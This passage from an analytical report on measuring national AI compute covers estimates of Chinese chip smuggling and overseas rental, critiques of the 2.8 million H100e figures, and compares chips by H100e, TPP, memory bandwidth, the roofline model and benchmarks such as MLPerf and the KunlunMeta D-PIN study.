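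Epoch AI also has two shares for China, and its customs-based estimate of where chips end up, about 10%, is twice the share by ownership. Adding chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips would raise the ownership figure to about 2 million H100e, or 10% of the world's 20 million. The two estimates could match by chance, because the customs data run into 2026 and smugglers try to keep chips out of customs records.

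The choice of definition also changes the gap between the United States and China. By ownership, five American companies have about 13 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies combined. By location, the United States has about seven times as much as China. Counting chips without adjusting for speed would shrink the gap again. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the customs data, says China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. The average chip in China therefore has about half the peak speed of the average chip elsewhere.

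### How many chips were smuggled?

Zakaria estimates that 452,000 H100e were smuggled, with a 90% range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Isabel Juniewicz gives a median of 660,000 and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Juniewicz estimated the amount of smuggled compute in two ways, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China.

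For the supply side, Juniewicz collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two of them make up almost 90% of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia equipment. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

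Juniewicz then reduced the total, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. Juniewicz assumed that about 25% of smuggling is detected, with a range from 10% to 80%, which means multiplying the adjusted total by between 1.25 and 10. The detection rate is mostly a guess, based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

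For the resale side, Juniewicz multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. The model assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After an upward adjustment for buyers who bypass the dealers, the median was 700,000 chips. The final estimate combines the two results, with more weight on the supply side.

Zakaria's estimate of 452,000 H100e is lower than Juniewicz's 660,000 partly because they assume different mixes of chips. Their chip counts are closer, at 378,000 and 466,000, but Juniewicz assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation. Zakaria also mistakenly treats CNAS's estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 as 140,000 H100e, although many of those chips were older A100s, and this error narrows the gap. Juniewicz puts the CNAS estimate at 103,000 H100e.

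Both estimates depend heavily on which cases are public. When the Supermicro case became public, Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the chip price in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would have bought about 180,000 H100e. Such records can disagree for innocent reasons, for example when goods travel through a third port. The gap is still good evidence that smuggling was large, but it doesn't show whether the total was 300,000 or a million.

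Smuggling also distorts other countries' totals. A chip imported into Malaysia and then smuggled to China is still in Malaysia's records, so Malaysia's compute can be overcounted as well as China's undercounted.

### How many chips do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Rental, which is generally legal under American export rules, is the largest and least certain part of Zakaria's sum. Zakaria started with plausible sizes for the clusters of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, added ranges for data centres elsewhere based on tender documents and press reports, and then applied a multiplier for unreported deals. The result was 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

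*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a far wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. It starts from the roughly 16 million H100e that American cloud providers hold and accounts for what American AI labs rent. The upper end is the most that could be available, and there is no evidence that Chinese companies rent close to that much.

Latency, the delay when data travels a long way, doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large training runs, although Zakaria doubts they can for this reason. During training, the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the cluster, so a developer in Beijing can start a run in Johor and collect the finished model afterwards. A reader of the article made the same objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Whether the rented chips sit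 in a few large clusters or many small ones matters more for training, but the estimate doesn't separate the two.

### Is the agreement evidence?

A day after Zakaria's article, Nick Corvino published a separate estimate for ChinaTalk, based on the work that Chinese AI systems do. It also came to 2.8 million H100e. The two analysts hadn't compared numbers beforehand, and Zakaria took the match as a sign that they might be roughly right.

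Corvino's calculation goes as follows:

1. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other inference need about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this takes 431,000 installed H100e.
3. Training needs another 128,000, which gives a total of about 558,000 after rounding.
4. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, so the full stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million.

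The final step multiplies everything by five because it assumes a figure of 20%, which comes from conversations and common assumptions in the field. Using 10% would give 5.6 million, and using 30% would give 1.9 million.

A more basic problem is that the estimate counts idle training chips twice. Steps 2 and 3 already allow for idle chips, for instance by assuming that training clusters run for only four months a year. Step 4 then divides by a utilisation rate that also includes training chips idle between runs. If 20% is the share of chips working at any moment, Step 4 should divide only the number of working chips by it, which is 237,000 for inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. That gives 271,000 ÷ 0.2, or about 1.4 million, half of Corvino's answer. The corrected figure happens to match the table's running total before smuggled and rented chips are added, and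 that match could just as easily be presented as confirmation.

The closeness of the two original figures would mean little even without this mistake. Each has a range extending a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2 on either side. Two sound, independent estimates with errors that large would land within 3% of each other only about one time in twenty, so agreement that close is mostly luck. Corvino acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out, and Zakaria would be "shocked" if the number were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

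Zakaria's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million is probably too wide for the stated 90% confidence. Its limits are almost exactly the sum of the four parts' low ends and the sum of their high ends, so all four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction for the total to reach either limit. If their errors were independent, the range would be closer to 2.2 to 4 million.

Some of the other matching estimates are not independent of each other. Zakaria took the sales of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips from Epoch AI, so the match with Epoch AI's ownership figure is not evidence that either is right. Both smuggling estimates build on the work of CNAS. The best evidence is the rough match between the official total and Zakaria's sum for chips in China, since the government presumably did not use Epoch AI's data. But the smuggling estimate is so uncertain that any total from about 1.5 to 2.7 million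 would have been compatible with Zakaria's figures.

### "6,000 times higher"

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, compared the ministry's official total for China in March, 1,882 EFLOPS, with the Chinese machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers. The article, which also appeared in The Star as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), raised the possibility of a "dark pool" of unreported compute.

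The ratio compares unlike things in at least three ways. The official total is in FP16, while the Top500 uses FP64. The official total is a peak rate, while the Top500 lists the rate a machine achieves on a test. The official total also covers AI chips across the country, while the Top500 is voluntary, and Chinese owners had largely stopped submitting their supercomputers.

The article says that the figures are not directly comparable and estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would be between 120 and 230 EFLOPS in the Top500's format. Even that range may be too high, because an H100 is about 29 times slower in ordinary FP64 than in FP16, which would leave about 65 EFLOPS.

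The denominator is just as unreliable. The ratio implies that all the Chinese machines on the list added up to about 0.3 exaflops. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that two months later a Chinese supercomputer debuted in first place, at 2.198 exaflops. Including it lowers the ratio from 6,000 to about 750. The same method would also imply a dark pool in the United States, because Google's 5 million H100e would be about 2,800 times as fast as El Capitan, the American machine that led the list at the time.

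### Which definition fits which decision

A treaty ceiling on national compute should start with the chips located in each country. Inspectors can visit a data centre, but they can't see who is using its chips remotely, and rental contracts can change overnight. Counting by location also includes each chip only once. If every country with large data centres joined, renting chips abroad would not get around the ceiling, because those chips would count toward the host's allowance. If some countries stayed out, members could build data centres there, so the treaty would need a rule that assigns those chips to the member whose companies own or rent them.

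An export quota is meant to limit how much compute another country's developers can use. But a licensing official sees only the destination of a shipment and the buyer's headquarters. A quota on shipments to China would miss the Johor cluster, and so would a quota on Chinese buyers if Oracle bought the chips. Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies rent more than twice as much compute abroad as they have legally bought from Nvidia and AMD. A government therefore needs data on location and ownership to run a quota, and a separate estimate of use to find out whether it works.

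For a legal threshold on training, the relevant definition of a country's compute is based on use. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies offer in the EU, including those trained elsewhere, so a count of chips on European soil would miss the foreign clusters that produce many of those models.

A national plan may need to count compute by location, ownership and access. The grid operator has to know where the chips will be, and the science ministry has to know what researchers can use, including what they rent abroad. A government that worries about being cut off should count only the chips that are both on its territory and owned by its own companies. A foreign owner may have to obey its own government's orders to stop serving customers, and a host country can order a foreign-owned data centre on its territory to do so.

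## Is an operation worth the same on every chip?

Epoch AI, ChinaTalk and China's industry ministry all calculate their totals by adding up the peak operations per second of different chips. The sum makes sense only if an operation on one chip gets about as much AI work done as an operation on another. Often it doesn't, because chips differ in the number formats they handle well, how fast they can fetch data, and the quality of the software that runs on them.

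### The formulas for H100e and TPP

For one type of chip, Epoch AI calculates:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit rate of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit rate of an H100)

The H100's rate is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI accepts rates for either FP8 or INT8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers, and uses "dense" rates, which assume the chip does every multiplication instead of skipping zeros. Choosing a different reference chip would multiply every country's total by the same number, so comparisons between countries would not change.

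American export officials use total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the legal definition, which is "2 x 'MacTOPS' x 'bit length of the operation'", added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, so the 2 turns steps into operations as data sheets count them. In plainer terms:

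TPP = peak rate in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The rate is the highest the manufacturer claims. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest counts. For chips that can skip zeros, TPP uses "the values for processing of dense matrices (e.g., without sparsity)". An H100 therefore has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. Using the sparse rate from Nvidia's data sheet would double this.

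In FP8, the same chip gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which differs only by rounding. When halving the bits doubles the rate, TPP is the same in every format, and one H100e is about 15,800 TPP. The two measures then rank chips identically and share the same weaknesses.

The United States has had to replace such a formula before. Until 2006, export rules measured computers by "composite theoretical performance", which also counted operations on short numbers. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials from four departments concluded that this formula rated cheap off-the-shelf systems on a par with special-order vector computers, which mattered far more for national security. TPP counts operations on short numbers again because AI uses them, and this brings back the risk of rating unlike machines as equal.

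### Seven chips in several orders

The table compares chips by the quantities that makers publish. Rates are for dense computation, in trillions of operations per second. Most figures are manufacturers' specifications collected in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Shanghai company KunlunMeta. Huawei has not published chip-level specifications for the Ascend 910B, so its row uses outside estimates. The last row covers the LX2, a Chinese processor that the computer scientist Jack Dongarra describes in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026).

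| Chip | FP16 rate | 8-bit rate | H100e | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 2,615 | 1.32 | 20,900 | 5.3 | 192 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 80 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 141 |
| LX2 | 241 | 960 | 0.49 | 7,680 | 4.0 | 32 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 376 | about 670 | 0.34 | about 6,000 | 1.6 | 64 |
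| AMD MI308X | 233 | 466 | 0.24 | 3,730 | 5.3 | 192 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 0.15 | 2,370 | 4.0 | 96 |

The MI300X leads or ties in every column, but the ranking of the other chips depends heavily on the column. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within American export limits, comes last by operations but beats the H100 on both memory measures. AMD's MI308X is similar, with the same memory as the MI300X but 18% of its operation rate. Huawei's 910B has more than twice the H20's operation rate but only 40% of its memory bandwidth.

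Newer chips extend the range by operations, to about 2.3 H100e for Google's TPUv7 and, according to ChinaTalk, about 2.5 for Nvidia's B200.

Even this simple conversion can go wrong. ChinaTalk counts 32,500 MI308X chips in China as 21,523 H100e, or 0.66 each. AMD's FP8 rate for the MI308X gives 0.24 each, or about 7,700 H100e in total. Dividing the MI300X's FP16 rate by the H100's FP8 rate also gives 0.66, so the error may come from using the wrong chip's rate in the wrong number format. It adds about 14,000 H100e, roughly 3% of ChinaTalk's figure for legally purchased foreign chips.

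### Does the number format matter?

Epoch AI recognises that using other number formats, or TPP, can give different ratios between chips, but writes that "in most cases this choice does not matter" because peak rates usually double when the number of bits is halved.

The table supports this for FP16 and 8-bit operations on ordinary AI chips. The H200, H20, MI300X and MI308X are each worth the same number of H100s in both formats. The 910B is worth 0.38 H100s in FP16 and 0.34 in 8 bits, a 12% gap. That is not much larger than the 6% margin Li and colleagues put on its FP16 rate. A national total made up mostly of such chips will hardly change with the format, as long as every chip in it uses the same one.

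The rule fails when one chip has hardware for a format and another doesn't. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, has units for FP4, while the H100 gets no speedup from numbers that short. If a B200 runs twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, its value rises from 2.5 to about 5 H100s. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, America would produce 21 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if Blackwell chips are counted at their FP8 rate, or 49 times as much at their FP4 rate. Both leads are very large, but a negotiator setting national ceilings could not treat them as equivalent.

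Lists that mix number formats cause more obvious errors. *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers*, an online table of chips, lists peaks of 380,000 for Amazon's Inferentia2 and 190,000 for Amazon's Trainium in the same column. A label further along shows that the first figure is in INT8 and the second in FP16. Under the usual doubling rule, the two chips are equally fast. Alibaba's HanGuang 800, at about 314,000 in INT8, looks 65% faster than Trainium but would be about 17% slower in the same format.

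China's national total is similarly ambiguous. Xinhua labelled the ministry's 2,185 EFLOPS as FP16, which makes it about 2.2 million H100e. But Li and colleagues say the country's statistical convention, including a national standard from 2026, converts everything to theoretical peaks in FP32. If the 2,185 were really in FP32 and the doubling rule held, the total would be about 4.4 million H100e. The FP16 label is probably right, because Xinhua applied it to that specific figure. Li and colleagues also describe checks that the press announcements leave out. Operators report every quarter, inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms at random, and provincial officials look at electricity and traffic meters. Those checks could expose machines that don't exist, but meter readings cannot show which number format was used to calculate the reported capacity.

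#### LineShine in H100s

LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that entered the Top500 in first place in June 2026, is a much stranger case. It has no GPUs. Each of its roughly 22,680 nodes contains two LX2 processors, which are general-purpose processors with matrix-multiplication units built in. Dongarra lists the machine's peak in four formats, and dividing each by the H100's rate in the same format gives four sizes for one machine:

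| Format | LineShine peak (EFLOPS) | One H100 (trillions per second) | LineShine in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 2.7 | 67 | 40,000 |
| FP32 | 5.4 | 67 | 81,000 |
| FP16 | 11 | 989 | 11,000 |
| INT8 | 40.2 | 1,979 | 20,000 |

The largest answer is seven times the smallest. The FP64 row uses the H100's rate for multiplying matrices. With the chip's ordinary FP64 rate of about 34 trillion operations per second, the answer in that row would be 79,000.

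Chips differ in their relative speeds across formats because designers choose how much silicon to give each format. LineShine's designers kept FP64 fast for scientific simulation, and the machine's rate doubles at each step from FP64 to FP32 to FP16. Nvidia built the H100 mainly for AI, so it is far faster in FP16 than in FP32.

An analyst interested in AI can ignore the first two rows, but a gap of nearly two remains. Epoch AI's formula gives 20,000, because it accepts INT8. For training, 11,000 is the better figure, since training usually needs floating-point numbers, which can represent very large and very small values at once. (Dongarra's INT8 figure for one node implies 43.5 EFLOPS for the whole machine instead of 40.2, which would widen the gap to a full factor of two.)

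The same difference affects TPP. One LX2 has a TPP of about 3,860 in FP64, FP32 and FP16, but 7,680 in INT8. One threshold in the American rules is 4,800, so a chip like this would fall below it if the rules counted only floating-point rates.

But LineShine's 11 EFLOPS in FP16 are only about 0.5% of the ministry's total for China. Epoch AI's statement therefore works well for the totals of large countries with many GPUs, but poorly for countries whose main machine is a scientific supercomputer.

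### The roofline model

Memory is a bigger problem than format. The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson introduced in 2009, gives a simple upper limit on the speed of a chip that has to wait for data.

Suppose that a job performs I operations for every byte that the chip reads from its memory. If the memory delivers B bytes per second, it can keep the arithmetic units supplied for at most B × I operations per second. The arithmetic units themselves cannot go faster than the peak rate P. Whichever limit is lower applies:

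attainable rate = the smaller of P and B × I

A chip's maximum speed on a workload rises with I, the number of operations the workload performs per byte moved to or from memory, until I reaches P ÷ B, the chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Below that threshold, extra arithmetic speed is useless because memory bandwidth sets the limit. Above it, the limit stays flat and extra memory bandwidth is useless. In FP16 the threshold is 295 operations per byte for the H100, 235 for the Ascend 910B, 206 for the H200 and 37 for the H20.

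#### How many operations per byte does AI need?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip reads every weight in the model and does one multiplication and one addition with it. A weight in FP16 takes up two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte it reads. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so it can reach 3.35 trillion operations per second on this task, about a third of one percent of its peak.

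Operators avoid this waste by serving many users at once, so that reading the weights once can produce a token for each user. With 32 users, the ratio rises to about 32 operations per byte. In practice it is lower, because the chip must also read the data it has stored about each user's conversation.

When a chip reads a user's prompt, by contrast, all the tokens are available in advance, so it can process hundreds of them each time it reads the weights, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Training is similar because the chip processes long texts in large batches.

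The roofline gives the following limits for the two chips, in trillions of operations per second:

| Operations per byte | H100 | H20 | One H20 in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 1.19 |
| 32 | 107 | 128 | 1.19 |
| 44 | 147 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 335 | 148 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 989 | 148 | 0.15 |

An H20 is worth between 0.15 and 1.19 H100s, and the standard conversion uses the lowest value. That value is right for large-scale training, at least when ignoring the links between chips.

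#### 1.5 million H20s

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, and converts them to 223,658 H100e. By memory bandwidth the same chips come to:

1,495,352 × 4.0 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.79 million H100s

That is eight times as many. Converting by memory size also gives 1.79 million, because the H20 has 1.2 times the H100's memory and about 1.2 times its bandwidth.

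It would be wrong to add the H20s' 1.79 million H100e by memory bandwidth to a total that counts every other chip by operations. The choice of measure also changes the comparison between suppliers. ChinaTalk's 600,000 Ascend 910Bs come to about 202,000 H100e by operations, nearly the same as the H20s, but about 287,000 by memory bandwidth, less than a sixth of the H20s. An official who wanted to know whether Nvidia or Huawei had done more for Chinese inference would see near parity by the first measure and a large Nvidia lead by the second. ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference, and uses H100e because it has no better measure.

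The high figure also has a weakness, because real inference includes reading prompts. Suppose an H100 spends half its time reading prompts, where arithmetic is the limit, and half generating text, where memory is. An H20 would take 6.7 times as long over the first half and slightly less time over the second. Overall it would take about 3.8 times as long, making it worth 0.27 of an H100. If prompts took only a tenth of the H100's time, the H20 would be worth 0.70. The 1.5 million H20s would equal about 400,000 H100s in the first case and 1.05 million in the second. These shares of time are invented, but they show that a small amount of arithmetic-heavy work quickly lowers the value of a chip like the H20. Operators can avoid part of the loss by sending prompts to other chips.

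#### When the model doesn't fit

Comparing the H200 with the H100 is a natural test of the roofline, because the two chips have the same arithmetic rate but the H200 has 1.43 times the memory bandwidth. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, reports that the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on Llama 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights.

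That is more than the roofline limit of 1.43, so bandwidth cannot be the whole explanation. Memory size probably accounts for much of the rest. The model takes 140 GB in FP16 and an H100 has only 80 GB, so the operator must split the model between chips or store it in fewer bits. Either way, there is less room for serving many users at once. Wing also gives the example of a model with 405 billion weights, which needs about 1,053 GB in FP16, including overhead. A server with eight H100s has only 640 GB, but eight H200s or eight MI300Xs can hold the whole model.

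Memory size has become more important as people use AI for longer tasks. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3*, a benchmark of coding agents, reports that long conversations fill a chip's fast memory, so operators have to move data to slower memory and back. Erdil's *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025) gives a fuller model that combines the limits set by arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and network delay. It searches over ways of dividing a language model between chips to find the fastest speed at each cost per token.

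American export policy has moved partly in this direction. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), chips for China can get case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, only if they have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. Applicants must also state the chip's interconnect bandwidth, memory size and peak power. Because the rule limits TPP and memory bandwidth separately instead of combining them into one score, regulators don't have to decide how many operations a gigabyte per second of bandwidth is worth.

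### What measurement adds

The same rule requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample of the chips before export and confirm their specifications, which guards against a false data sheet. Measuring how much work a chip does requires a benchmark, a standard job that different machines run under the same conditions.

Supercomputing has long had two benchmarks that give different results. LINPACK, the Top500's test, solves linear equations in which nearly all the coefficients are nonzero. It does many operations per byte fetched from memory, so machines run close to their peak speed. HPCG solves equations in which almost all the coefficients are zero, and the machine has to look up the few that aren't. For each pair of operations, a multiplication and an addition, it typically fetches an 8-byte number and a 4-byte index of its position, which is about 0.17 operations per byte.

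LineShine reached 2.198 EFLOPS on LINPACK, 81% of its peak, but only 22.0 PFLOPS on HPCG, under 1% of its peak (a table in Dongarra's report gives 21.0). The roofline explains most of that drop. The machine's 45,360 processors have a combined memory bandwidth of about 181 million GB per second, which limits HPCG to roughly 30 PFLOPS at 0.17 operations per byte.

The gap between machines also depends on the benchmark. On LINPACK, LineShine is about five times as fast as Fugaku, an older Japanese machine with plenty of memory bandwidth, but on HPCG it is only about 1.4 times as fast. Frontier, an American machine, is about three times as fast as Fugaku on LINPACK but about 12% slower on HPCG.

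#### Benchmarks for AI

MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the best-known equivalent for AI. Companies submit results for the same models at the same accuracy, which makes it possible to compare chips of different makes. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a Hungarian report on the September results, shows that the order depends on the model:

- On DeepSeek R1, a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X chips came first.
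- On Llama 2 70B, AMD's platform was faster than Nvidia's GB200.
- On GPT-OSS 120B, Nvidia's GB300 led among systems with 8 chips and among those with 72.

An official who wanted to use MLPerf results to express AMD chips as a number of equivalent Nvidia chips would first have to choose which model's results to use, and each side in a negotiation would prefer a different model.

Benchmark results also change when the chips don't. HardverFokusz.hu reports that better software alone had made Nvidia's systems up to 1.6 times as fast since the v6.0 round. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (November 2026) describes software that gave B200s three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The company, which is promoting its own product, says this beats every comparable published result for the newer GB300. Anyone who had based a conversion rate between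 the two chips on published results would have had to reverse it that day. SemiAnalysis's *About InferenceX* warns that one-off benchmark results quickly go out of date, and that companies often submit software built specially for the test.

A single system can also produce very different scores on the same benchmark. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites MLCommons results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, a rack of 72 chips. With five requests at once, the rack produced 804 tokens per second, and nearly all users got their first token within a fifth of a second. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, 61 times as many, but the slowest tenth of users waited more than nine seconds for their first token. Most of the increase comes from batching, which raises the number of operations per byte, so the rack's measured speed depends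 on how long its owner is willing to make users wait.

Epoch AI has tried to build a better unit for inference, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) introduced it in November. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index counts in equivalents of the GB300 instead of the H100. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times over a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. If the index is right, a government that followed only H100 equivalents (H100e) would have missed more than half of the increase. The index would suit a national plan for AI services better than H100e does, but it would be of little use for measuring training capacity.

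#### The D-PIN study

The paper by Li and colleagues at KunlunMeta goes further by comparing data-sheet conversions with the company's own measurements. KunlunMeta runs D-PIN, a network of small computing sites, and wants a unit for billing customers for work on different makes of chip. Its data-sheet formula is a weighted average of a chip's five ratios to the H100, for arithmetic, memory size, memory bandwidth, links between chips and energy efficiency. The weights came from "industry experience", and choosing them is a separate problem.

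The second set of factors comes from the company's internal benchmarks:

| Chip | By FP16 operations alone | Data-sheet formula | Company's measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| MI300X | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.89 |
| Ascend 910B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Li and colleagues report that the data-sheet value is 74% above the measured value for AMD's MI300X and 31% below it for Huawei's Ascend 910B. By operations alone, an MI300X is worth about three and a half 910Bs, but by the measured factors it is worth 1.2. At 0.74 H100s each, ChinaTalk's 600,000 910Bs would be worth 444,000 H100s instead of 202,000.

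The MI300X result is easy to believe, since weak software can keep any chip far below its peak, but the 910B result is harder to explain. The 910B has 38% of the H100's arithmetic rate, 48% of its memory bandwidth and 44% of its link speed. If both chips ran close to their limits on a job that fits in memory, the 910B could reach at most about half of the H100's performance. A factor of 0.74 would require the H100 to run unusually badly, or the jobs to depend mainly on memory size, where the 910B has 80% of the H100's capacity. Li and colleagues suggest that the calibration may be compensating for differences in chip design, but say they cannot establish the cause.

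The paper also leaves out the tasks behind the factors, the batch sizes, the number of simultaneous requests, how long the tests ran, the dates, the raw results, and the calibrated weights with their error ranges. Li and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders therefore cannot recompute the measured factors, and they plan to release an internal calibration report. The company also has a commercial interest in a high factor for the 910B, because four of the ten servers at its trial site use that chip and a higher factor means more units to bill. It has no measurements for two other chips at the site, the H20 and MI308X, and uses the data-sheet formula for them.

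The study is good evidence that the two methods can disagree, but it does little to support any particular conversion rate. A negotiator offered 0.74 for the 910B could not check it. Anyone can at least repeat the arithmetic behind the data-sheet figure of 0.38, although the figure depends on an outsider's estimate of a chip that Huawei has never fully described.

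## How much of a country's peak capacity can go into training?

A single training run can use only a small share of a country's AI chips. Some chips are not installed yet, and many are busy serving users. Others are in clusters too small for the run. Even the chips used for the run lose time to failures and work well below their peak rate. After all these losses, a country with 1 million H100e could put between 0.1% and 18% of its peak operations into one 90-day run.

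### Chips that are not running yet

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that 69% of the AI compute Google owned at the end of 2025 was running (range 55% to 88%), as was 74% of Meta's (range 62% to 91%). Epoch AI had no count of idle chips, so it inferred these shares from how fast each company's purchases had grown, assuming that chips take between six weeks and six months to go from sale to service.

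There is little direct evidence of how long that delay is. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, said in 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware and start earning money from it, and later that it had cut this to weeks. But in early 2025 many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 waited months because the racks overheated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from about 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if the delay was three months, and about 12 million if it was six.

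A three-month delay leaves about 20% of the chips idle if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, but only about 6% if it grows 30% a year. If a national total counts chips only once a data centre has installed them, as China's apparently does, it already excludes most of these idle chips, and deducting them again would count the loss twice.

### Chips busy with other work

Most running AI chips don't work for the companies that train the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

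| Developer | AI compute used (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's running compute if 16 million H100e were running, and about half if 12 million were. OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. The rest went to smaller developers and to other kinds of AI, such as image generation, robotics and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, which probably used about half of Meta's chips. Google said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, which rents chips to others and runs Google's own models for corporate customers.

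The leading developers also use much of their compute for inference. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so nearly three quarters went to R&D. In 2025 the split was roughly even, which left about 900,000 H100e for R&D at the end of the year.

Only a small part of R&D compute spending goes into the training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that part at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that had to disclose their compute spending when they went public. Without one video model, MiniMax's figure falls to about 12%. The rest of the money pays for experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never release. Experiments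 use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

If all five developers divided their compute as OpenAI did, about 2% of the world's running AI chips would be working on the leading developers' final training runs at any time (38% × 50% × 10%). This part of the loss comes from business decisions, and in an emergency a government could order companies to pause experiments or serve fewer users.

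### How developers split one job across chips

Chips can only contribute to the same training run if they can exchange data fast enough. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, has 671 billion weights. At 32 bits each they take up 2.7 trillion bytes, which would fill the memory of 34 H100s. Training also has to store the intermediate results for the text being processed, called activations, and a running record of recent adjustments to each weight. Developers therefore divide the job between many chips, usually in several ways at once, as *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes:

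- In *data parallelism*, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and works on different training text. At each step, every group computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which to adjust it. The groups have to average their gradients before the next step, so they exchange as many numbers as the model has weights.
- In *pipeline parallelism*, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers of the model. It sends its activations to the group with the next layers, and later receives gradients for those activations in return.
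- In *tensor parallelism*, several chips share a single matrix multiplication. They have to combine their partial results within each layer, many times per step, so developers normally keep these chips in the same server or rack.

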